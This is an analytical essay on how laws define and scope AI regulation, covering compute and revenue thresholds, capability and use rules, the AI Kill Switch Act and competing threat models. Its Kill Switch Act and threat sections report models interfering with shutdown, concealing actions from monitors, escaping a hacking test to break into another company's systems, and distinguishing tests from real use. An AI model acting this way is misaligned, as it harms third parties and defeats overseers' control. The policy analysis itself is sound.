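The decision gives reason to doubt that a more exact definition would solve the problem of regulating a hard-to-define technology. The 1934 wording was fairly exact, and the majority's reading made it more so. But the wording described a mechanism, so the law did not cover a device that had nearly the same effect through a different mechanism. A law that defined AI by a particular training technique could be evaded in the same way. The majority did have a fair answer to the charge that it had made the law useless, since the law still covered every traditional machine gun.

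Alito's remedy was for Congress to amend the law. Members had proposed bills to ban bump stocks within days of the shooting, but none had passed by the time of the ruling, almost seven years later.

### Who fills the gaps

When Congress does not act, an agency may try to stretch an old statute to fit a new problem. Two weeks after *Cargill*, *Loper Bright* made that harder by overruling *Chevron*, a 1984 decision under which American courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute as long as it was reasonable. *Chevron* was itself a dispute over a definition. The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution, and the parties disagreed over whether a source was a whole plant or each polluting machine in it. AI laws raise a similar problem when they don't specify where one system ends and another begins.

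The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. The majority relied on a 1946 law that requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". It also thought that many ambiguities are unintentional, so courts should not presume that Congress meant to leave them to an agency. Kagan replied that agencies have the scientists, experience and political accountability to fill such gaps, while judges have none of these. She doubted that many judges would feel confident deciding, for example, whether an alpha amino acid polymer is a protein.

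Agencies can still try to persuade a court to accept their reading of a statute, which carries more weight if they adopted it when the statute was new and have kept to it since. That is awkward for an agency that regulates AI, because changes in the technology may give it good reason to change its reading. In *Cargill*, the majority held the firearms agency's reversal on bump stocks against it, among other things.

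The majority in *Loper Bright* noted that Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term. One statute, for example, requires companies to report defects at nuclear facilities that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase in its regulations. Courts check that the agency stays within its powers and gives reasons for its decisions, but they do not substitute their own definition. A legislature could do the same for "AI system" if it wrote that power into the law.

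### When the technology changes within months

For AI, an overly narrow definition is a bigger problem than a vague one. The definition of a machine gun had been in force for more than eighty years when the Las Vegas shooting exposed the gap in it. AI developers change their methods far more often, but legislatures don't amend statutes any faster for AI. *Loper Bright* makes this worse in the United States because it limits what an agency can do to fix a definition in the meantime. The European Commission is not in a much stronger position, since its guidelines on the definition of AI do not bind the courts.

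Vagueness is easier to manage, because a legislature can lower the penalties or let companies ask for a ruling in advance. But rapid change makes it risky for a law to set its limit by whatever is current. Oklahoma's "current rate" was a problem partly because wages varied from time to time. A criminal law against releasing a model "more capable than those currently available" would have a similar problem, because a developer might not know what its competitors had released that week or how a court would rank the models.

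The speed of change also gives legislatures a reason to keep the basic definition loose. The Knight Institute essay *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* treats AI as a group of tools with a "family resemblance". It borrows the mathematician Hannah Fry's description of a machine that receives data, a goal and feedback, and works out for itself how to reach the goal. The essay acknowledges that this leaves some borderline cases to settle, and that vague language can make people miss important changes or overreact to small ones. A loose description is good enough for deciding which systems a regulator should look into, but a law that can send people to prison needs a more exact one.

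So the syllogism fails because its first premise is false, but a poor definition can still cause problems. If a law's definition is unclear, companies have to pay for legal advice, courts have to hear more cases, and some people will obey rules that were never meant for them. If the definition is narrow, developers have a reason to design around it. In a particular case, these problems could outweigh the law's benefits.

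An inexact definition causes the fewest problems in a law about the most powerful models, because their developers would struggle to persuade a court that their products were not AI. It causes more problems in a law about public benefits, because an agency might escape the law by switching to regression.

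## What can rules target instead of "AI"?

An AI law's scope definition, which settles what and whom the law applies to, doesn't have to depend on the word "AI". A legislature can base duties on how much computing went into a model, which company built it, what tests show it can do, what people use it for, or what a system has permission to access and do.

After criticizing definitions of AI, Schuett advised legislators to start from the risk they want to reduce and regulate its main causes, which he sorted into techniques, applications and capabilities. He assessed these against his six requirements and found that all three did well on precision and ease of use, where "AI" had mostly done badly. But each still missed cases that a law should cover, and only applications avoided covering too much. For instance, a rule for systems that can move physical objects would cover vending machines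 as well as industrial robots, although only the robots are likely to crush somebody.

His remedy was to combine elements. A law might cover "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning", which leaves out the software that unlocks a phone. But each added element narrows the law and gives people another way to avoid it. A police force could avoid this one by buying software trained without supervised learning.

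| Target | A rule that uses it | When it can be applied | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The EU's presumption that models above 10^25 operations pose systemic risk | Before training | Small models that imitate large ones |
| The company | The $500 million revenue test in three American states | Before training | Well-funded developers with few customers |
| Measured capability | The EU's power to designate models with "high-impact capabilities" | After training | Abilities that testers fail to find |
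| Use | The AI Act's list of high-risk uses | When someone puts the system to use | Crimes, and uses that nobody listed |
| Access | The EU's limits on fully automated decisions about people | Before the system starts work | Systems that get around their permissions |

### Counting operations

Compute was not on Schuett's list, but it has become the usual trigger for laws on frontier models. It is a proxy, something measurable used in place of the danger the rule is meant to address.

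Anyone who knows two facts about a language model can estimate its training compute. One is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The other is the number of tokens, or words and pieces of words, in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. So:

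operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, was about this size.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The example model is well over that threshold but well under the 10^26 operations that define a "frontier model" in California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The developer would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold with the same number of parameters.

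The formula covers only the main training run. California also counts fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) and other material changes. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, published in July 2025, also count the computing a developer uses to generate artificial training data. They use a much lower figure, 10^23 operations, as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all, provided it can produce language, or images or video from text.

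New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use California's threshold. Both take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one core template. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the threshold matches the earlier one in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

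The three laws don't share a definition of AI. California and New York use wording close to the OECD's, while Illinois, in *Public Act 104-0538*, takes its definition from a state law on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. The difference hardly matters, because whether a developer has any duties depends on the compute test.

The main argument for targeting compute is that a developer usually knows before training starts whether it will cross a threshold, because it has to budget for chips. Under California law, a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a model on which it intends to use enough computing power, long before anyone can test the result. In the EU, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Outsiders can also roughly check a company's compute figure against its chips and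 cloud bills.

California's legislators wrote these advantages into the law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether anyone else can verify the answer. It's hard to think of a test of a model's abilities that would do as well on all three.

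### Why compute drifts away from danger

An operation count measures the effort that went into a model, which is an increasingly poor guide to what the model can do.

A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated partly because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year, then three years after a legislature chose a threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer could match a model at that threshold with an eighth of the computing, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations. That is far below the American threshold of 10^26 and only just above the European one of 10^25.

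Another is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model can pick up much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, according to JD Supra. The amended law's definition of a frontier model has no clause on distillation.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by running more computation when people use it, and that computation doesn't count towards a training threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters performs about 8 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. If it works through a problem in 100,000 tokens before answering, it does 500 times as much computation as it would for a 200-token answer, and it may solve problems that it would otherwise get wrong.

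A fixed threshold can also become too broad. As chips get cheaper, ordinary models cross it, and their developers have to follow rules meant for frontier models. Legislators can let an agency change the threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow this for its threshold of 10^26, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). California's department can only make recommendations to the legislature.

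California's legislators acknowledged this weakness in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and may need another law. A compute threshold seems best used as a simple way to decide whose models deserve a closer look, because it misleads people who treat it as a measure of danger.

### Regulating the company

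Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that legislators should focus less on models and more on the companies that make them. Much of the risk depends on how a company behaves, such as how well it guards its models against theft and how it uses them internally before release. A company may also be developing many versions of a model at once, so regulators applying rules model by model would have to keep deciding which version counts. Bank regulators similarly supervise the whole bank rather than approve each loan. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested basing regulation on triggers such as a company's annual spending on AI research and development, and gave $1 billion as an example threshold.

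The state laws partly do this. California requires anyone who trains a frontier model to meet some basic duties, such as publishing a short report on each new model and telling the state about serious safety incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a rich company from avoiding this extra duty by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

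Revenue is a strange way to measure a laboratory, though, because a company can build a powerful model before it has any customers. A start-up that spent $3 billion of its investors' money on a frontier model and sold nothing would have only the basic duties.

New York originally had a better test for this case. Its law applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. The change gave developers a common standard across the states but removed a trigger that was closer to what Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind. New York kept some limits of its own, applying the law only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state and exempting accredited universities there when they do academic research.

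Company tests can also miss firms that modify other people's models. California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the required amount of compute. A small firm that downloads an open-weight model and trains it a little further does not meet this definition, even if it removes the model's safeguards. The EU's guidelines treat a firm that modifies a model as its provider if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute, which would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations for the example model. Removing safeguards takes far less compute, so the EU rule would miss the small firm too.

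### Testing what a model can do

People worry about what a model can do, so the most direct trigger would be a test of its capabilities. The AI Act takes this approach in principle. Its real criterion for systemic risk is "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On its own, this would be as hard to apply as Oklahoma's "current rate". The Act makes it workable with a compute threshold, presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The company can argue that its model does not, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

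The American states require large frontier developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but let the developers choose those thresholds. A developer can set them high and still comply fully, as long as it keeps the commitments in its published plan. The people who know the models best therefore set the tests, but they also have the most to gain from lenient ones.

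A more basic problem with capability tests is that they come late. Developers can't test a model until they have trained it, and by then a thief may already have copied it. The results also show only the minimum a model can do. If testers can't get a model to plan a cyberattack, a more patient user with better tools may still succeed later. And if finding a dangerous capability brings expensive duties, the company has a reason not to look hard.

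Rules about abilities are also hard to word. Schuett doubted that anyone could define human-level general ability precisely enough for a law, and proposed regulating narrower abilities that might lead to it. One was "recursive self-improvement", which he defined as an agent's ability to improve its own performance iteratively. Read literally, that definition could cover a spam filter that learns from each message its users mark as junk.

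### Regulating uses

A law can also regulate what people do with a model rather than the model itself. Schuett quotes the legal scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley, who say that people need rules against unsafe driving, not a rule to decide whether a car with some autonomous features is a robot. San Francisco and Boston took this approach when they restricted their governments' use of facial recognition. Some states have looked at companion chatbots, mental-health treatment and automated decision-making, according to ZwillGen (2025). The AI Act's high-risk list is the largest example.

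This approach works best when the harm happens in a particular place and someone identifiable is in charge there. An employer knows that it is hiring people, whatever software it uses. A law on hiring decisions that didn't mention AI would also avoid the question of whether logistic regression counts as AI.

Schuett himself would not go that far. He criticised the 2021 draft of the AI Act for treating recruiting systems that use simple statistics the same as those that use machine learning, because he thought the risks differ. The risks may differ in how easily an inspector can find the fault, but a test based on technique has the same drawback here as in a law on public benefits.

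Rules on use are much weaker against the dangers that people associate with frontier models. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so its developer can't check a list of regulated uses to see whether the rules apply. Someone who wants to make a pathogen will not register as a high-risk deployer. A model can also do damage inside the company developing it, before anyone has put it to use. For these cases, a legislature needs a rule that applies before a model is used.

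### Limiting access and permissions

Schuett compared two virtual assistants, one that reminds people of their friends' birthdays and another that can buy things. The same model could run both, but the second is riskier because it has access to somebody's money. A rule can limit that access without anyone measuring how clever the model is.

The EU has had such a rule since before chatbots were common. Its data-protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that affect them legally or in similarly significant ways. A program may recommend refusing a loan, but in many cases a person has to make the decision.

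Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes a general case for such limits. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, sums up an agent's effect on the world as:

impact = IKC + KC + C

Here *I* is intelligence, *K* is the agent's relevant knowledge, and *C* is control, the set of actions it can carry out. Each runs from 0 to 1. An agent can have an effect by discovering something new and acting on it (IKC), by following known instructions (KC), or simply by having power over something important (C). If all three scores are 1, the total is 3. Halving intelligence reduces it to 2.5, while halving control reduces it to 1.5.

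That result follows from how Luuk wrote the formula, so it isn't evidence by itself. But the idea behind it is plausible. A crude program connected to a power grid's controls can cause a blackout that a brilliant program connected to nothing could not.

Luuk also ran simulations in which agents made progress by testing ideas. More intelligent agents were better at picking useful ideas to test, but each test took every agent the same time. An agent's chance of testing a useful idea is *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*, where *β* is the chance that it picks the best idea available instead of choosing at random, and *r* is the share of ideas that are useful. When one idea in ten is useful, an agent with a *β* of 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with a *β* of 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the more intelligent agent progresses about 4.8 times as fast. This ratio grows as useful ideas become rarer, but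 it can never exceed 0.9/0.1, which is nine.

He then made some steps wait for authorisation. In a simulated digital setting, the abler agent's advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Much of this drop is arithmetic. If one agent needs 10 days for a job and another needs 86, a compulsory 40-day wait raises the totals to 50 and 126, a ratio of about 2.5. The abler agent still finishes first, but the 40-day delay matters for safety because it gives people time to notice what the agent is doing.

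Luuk advises auditing what AI systems connected to infrastructure can do, requiring more than one person and a physical device to approve the most consequential actions, and letting models advise by default but act only with permission. He would also keep dangerous knowledge out of training data and the sources that models can search.

The obvious alternative to limiting access is to limit intelligence directly, which a compute threshold might do if it worked as a ceiling. Luuk acknowledges that less intelligent agents made slower progress in all his scenarios. But he argues that developers will resist this limit because weaker models are less useful, and that a weak model with the wrong permissions is still dangerous. However, developers have just as much reason to resist limits on access, because customers buy agents for the range of things they can do. Luuk concedes that this commercial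 pressure exists.

Luuk's argument is weakest where software acts only on other software. In his simulations, a perfect agent needed 902 units of time in the physical setting and 9.4 in the digital one, mainly because he had made each physical test take a hundred times as long. He rightly describes the simulations as an illustration of his assumptions, not a model of real AI systems. In a digital setting, an agent can try thousands of ways around a restriction in an afternoon, and if it finds one, it can do more than its formal permissions allow. Access rules also can't do much about an open-weight model on a private computer, where the user decides what the model can use.

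### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, is a bill in Congress that combines these triggers. It would require some companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users, stop a system from running and shut it down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain incidents. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The details here follow the text dated 13 July on Lieu's website.

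The bill covers an AI system only if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. Suppose a cloud company charges $2 an hour for a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The 3.6 × 10^25-operation model would take 25 million chip-hours and cost $50 million, so it would fall outside. A model at California's threshold would cost about $139 million and fall inside. If the price of computing then halved, a new model that used the same amount of computing would cost about $69 million and fall outside. The word "developed" could include failed runs and experiments as well as the final training, which would raise these totals.

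The company must meet three conditions: it operates the technology or a system that includes it, makes it available to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. An interviewee told TechTarget that very few companies will reach that sum, which should reassure businesses that merely use AI.

The revenue test is narrower than California's because it counts only money earned from the technology itself. A conglomerate with $100 billion in sales would not be covered if it had earned only $50 million from its model. If "such technology" means one particular system, a model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026 and would fall outside the bill for its first year, however powerful it was. A court might avoid this by treating successive versions as one technology. The Secretary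 could also fix it, since the bill requires the department to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days and every year after.

The bill borrows its definition of AI, which refers to "human-defined objectives", from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative law. Weitzel's worry about that phrase has some force here, because the bill is about machines that stop obeying. But the definition depends only on what a system *can* do for human-defined objectives, so a system that has begun to pursue other goals could presumably still meet it.

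The testing exclusion is a more serious gap. The department can order a shutdown only after a "covered incident", such as interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, or a loss-of-control scenario. Each counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults.

Suppose a company gives an unreleased model a hacking exercise, and the model leaves the test environment and breaks into another company's computers. Something like this happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, and Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would reach such a case. The company running the test could make three arguments:

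- It has never offered the model to anyone and has earned nothing from it, so the model is not the kind of technology that makes a company subject to the bill.
- The break-in began during a structured test, so it was not a covered incident.
- The model was pursuing the goal it had been given, which was to hack something, so this was not a loss of control.

None of these is certain to succeed. A company that already sells a qualifying model is subject to the bill, and its duties might extend to its unreleased models, because the cost test doesn't require a release. The bill also defines red-teaming as something done in a controlled environment, which another company's server is not. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", which may be broad enough to cover the whole episode. If it is, the bill would not require the company to report the break-in, and the department could not order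 it to shut the model down. The annual updates would not change this, because they don't extend to the definition of a covered incident.

The drafters had a good reason to exclude some testing incidents. Testers deliberately put models in situations where they might resist shutdown, and a company that had to file a federal report each time would run fewer tests. California's exclusion is narrower. It exempts a model's deception of its developer only if the deception occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". California's reporting rules also cover models that a company uses only internally. But most other incidents are reportable there only if they involve death, injury or very large losses, so a break-in that only exposed data might not qualify either.

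Congress could close the gap by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment. The exclusion would still cover a model that tried to disable its off switch in a sealed laboratory, but if a model reached a third party's computer, that would count as an incident.

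## Which threats should the limits guard against?

A shutdown order that the AI Kill Switch Act would allow might stop a program that was breaking into strangers' computers. It would not help a woman rejected by a hiring program because of her age, since that program would be following its owner's instructions. A legislature has to say what harm it fears and how that harm would happen before it can judge a limit on AI.

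Engineers use threat models to describe who or what could cause which harm, and how. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does this for six catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, environmental damage, and both sudden and gradual loss of control, tracing each step by step from an initial hazard to the harm.

The steps in an attack show where a limit would work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of phishing in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). An attacker searches social media for employees who have posted personal details, has a language model write each of them a persuasive email, and uses the passwords they give away to enter the company's accounts. It is hard to train the model to refuse, because it receives only a request for a persuasive email, and marketers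 make the same request. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better because they act where the attack is easier to recognize.

People can also see different threats in the same event. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, prompted an urgent meeting between bank chiefs, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The obvious worry for a bank is that thieves will use such a model, which Anthropic could guard against by vetting its customers. But *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) argues that policymakers should treat Mythos as a warning about loss of control. If that is right, vetting customers offers little protection, because the model could cause trouble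 inside an approved company too. It would be more useful to limit which systems the model can reach.

### Five kinds of threat

*Misuse* occurs when a person uses AI to do harm. In September 2025, Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, with little human involvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but it leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. Limits on misuse include restricting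 who can use a model and what it will answer, and checking orders for the biological materials an attacker would need.

*Accidents* are unintended harms, usually caused by a company selling or using a system that isn't reliable enough for the job. AI systems still invent facts, write faulty code and give misleading advice. Agents are riskier because people have less chance to step in before a mistake does damage. Long-standing remedies such as inspection and liability can help. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that garment factories, meatpackers and steamboat companies all neglected safety while other people suffered the consequences, until regulation made the companies bear them. Something similar happened to the self-driving car company Cruise, which deployed its cars aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo.

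*Loss of control* occurs when an AI system itself does something that people object to and cannot stop, even if no user is criminal or careless. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities for this, but they relied on evidence published before December 2025. A year later, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that frontier models had "gone rogue with unauthorized cyberattacks". Those attacks don't meet Bengio and colleagues' definition, which requires a system to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, but they do make the earlier reassurance out of date. The limits against this threat are restricted permissions, isolated test environments and working off switches.

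Other harms are *spread across society*, and thousands of employers, agencies and users cause them together. Hiring software can repeat the same bias in every office that uses it. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for people starting out in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. They also report early evidence that relying on AI tools weakens critical thinking. An off switch doesn't help here, because each system may be working well. Anti-discrimination law can deal with biased hiring software, and Senator Mark Warner has proposed a fund to retrain workers.

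*Concentration of power* can also happen without a malfunction. A few companies, or a government, might gain an advantage over everyone else because they alone have the best models. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, which is strong evidence that ownership is concentrated. The claim that they will use it to dominate politics rests mostly on an argument from history. The limits here are competition law, wide access to models and legal restraints on the state.

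### When a limit on one threat worsens another

Restricting access to a powerful model is a reasonable way to limit misuse. If only vetted companies can use it, anyone else who wants to misuse it has to steal it or wait for someone to publish an equally capable one. Releasing a model's weights lets anyone use it, and the developer cannot recall them.

But restricting access also determines who benefits. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay by a former White House staffer who contributed to the Trump administration's AI strategy, argues that the few with access will probably be those who already have economic and political power, including the federal government. They would use the technology out of public view.

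A closed model may not reduce misuse. If developers make their models useless for finding software flaws, a hospital loses a way to check its own systems, while a determined attacker can train another model to find them. The hospital is no better off if the models can still find flaws but only large technology companies may use them. So a government that restricts access for security reasons should care whether hospitals, schools and power companies are among those allowed to use the models.

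Preventing misuse can also conflict with protecting privacy. A model could tell a marketer from a phisher more easily if it knew a lot about the user. But Narayanan and Kapoor reject this idea because a model with access to everyone's personal information would give thieves another way to steal it. A legislature therefore can't protect people from every threat by choosing the strictest limit, and has to decide which threats matter most.

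### How three official texts choose

California's SB 53 puts figures on catastrophe. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

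- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty figure and the kinds of conduct as alternatives, but the statute requires both. Under the statute, a model that might escape its developer's control without endangering anyone would not pose a catastrophic risk.

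The casualty figure is a political choice. An earlier draft set it at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The words "foreseeable and material" matter at least as much. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, New York's RAISE bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. If a model had a one-in-twenty chance of helping someone release a nerve agent, that harm would be foreseeable but hardly probable.

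SB 53's definition leaves out some very large harms. If a model helped fraudsters steal $20,000 from each of 100,000 people, the total would be $2 billion, but no theft would come near the threshold if each counted as a separate incident. Criminals who used a model to attack a power grid while supervising every step would also fall outside the clause on cyberattacks, however many people they hurt. The 2025 attacks with Claude would be hard to classify, because a human group was behind them but the model did much of the work. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

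The EU lists threats in its voluntary Code of Practice, which offers developers a way to comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives no casualty figure. Under it, developers of models with systemic risk must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, such as using personalised deception to distort a whole population's beliefs.

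They must also look for other systemic risks, and the chapter's examples include discrimination, damage to democratic processes and concentration of power. This duty is less demanding than it looks, because developers draw up the list of these risks themselves and a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination by a simple CV scorer would not count, so a rejected applicant would have to rely on the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses.

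In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They use "systemic" for risks from the widespread use of AI, such as lost jobs, whereas the AI Act uses the word for large-scale harm from particular models. They narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI's capabilities, leaving out the bias, privacy, copyright and environmental problems that the 2025 edition had addressed. More than a hundred experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers, but it imposes no duties and recommends no policies.

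| Threat | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Always | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Only without meaningful human oversight | Always | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Always | Yes |
| Manipulation | No | Always | Yes |
| Lost jobs | No | If the developer finds a systemic risk | Yes |
| Discrimination | No | If the developer finds a systemic risk | No |
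| Concentration of power | No | If the developer finds a systemic risk | No separate chapter |

The first few rows of the table show some agreement on the threats. An American state, the EU and an international panel all chose weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This is partly because all three were writing about frontier models, and a labour ministry would have produced a different list.

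### Withstanding harm or preventing it

Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", powerful but manageable by ordinary means. Their main defence against misuse is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When internet worms began causing billions of dollars in damage, companies improved their browsers and operating systems, patched flaws faster and paid people to report them, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that the change was painful. For a while, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading online shops and search engines.

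They would also rely on existing law. American regulators were applying their rules on employment, credit, housing and public benefits to predictive software years before ChatGPT, as *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recounts. Such rules apply whether or not the software counts as AI, and they work best when people can trace the harm. Investigators can usually connect a crash to a vehicle, but researchers still dispute what social media algorithms do to users. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulators have been slow to act there.

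Kapoor and Narayanan's case against restricting models rests on three features that make a government intervention "extraordinary": it acts before anyone has demonstrated the harm, it burdens people who are not directly responsible, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. The American government once imposed export controls on encryption software because criminals might use it, but later relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan add that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government that wanted to keep a capability from spreading would need ever harsher rules. They accept that a short delay can give defenders time to prepare.

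"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. For example, early in 2025, astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. More observation is unlikely to do the same for a 10% estimate of the risk of nuclear war.

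Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, objects that resilience means nothing if humanity goes extinct. He is right that nobody recovers from extinction, and that is a good reason to work on prevention even if the risk is fairly low. But it doesn't establish how likely extinction is or which limits would make it less likely. The EU Code takes a milder form of the same position. It endorses the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and it counts speed and irreversibility among the features that can make a risk systemic.

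Much of the disagreement is about speed. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. Slow spread would give workers time to retrain and hospitals time to secure their computers. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt a technology, so slow adoption protects hospitals less than it protects jobs.

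Narayanan and Kapoor's weakest argument is that a system which dangerously misread its instructions would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. This assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as it does later, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. It also assumes that the tests are safe, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test. Narayanan and Kapoor do expect some deception, but they consider it an engineering problem that better AI will also help detect.

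A third group complains that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms people are already suffering. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They write that if AI is a normal technology, harms such as discrimination, job losses and mass surveillance matter far more than the catastrophic risks. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, their case against strict safety laws doesn't extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or environmental damage. The narrower scope of the 2026 international report partly supports the complaint, although Bengio and colleagues say they wanted to complement a United Nations panel that covers the broader concerns.

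American politics in late 2026 gives less support to the claim that fear of catastrophe pushes other concerns off the agenda. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists proposals on data centers, workers' welfare and civil rights alongside those on frontier safety, and voters had just approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centers. These concerns may still compete with frontier safety for time in a Congress that passes few laws.

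### Washington changes its mind

A draft executive order that leaked in late 2025 called the catastrophic risk of AI a "purely speculative suspicion". According to Hyperdimensional, the people who held this view saw the states' transparency laws as a bigger threat than the catastrophes those laws addressed.

In June 2026, after Mythos and the April meeting with the banks, President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that set up a testing programme for frontier models. The programme was officially voluntary, but Hyperdimensional describes the result as compulsory licensing. The administration revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

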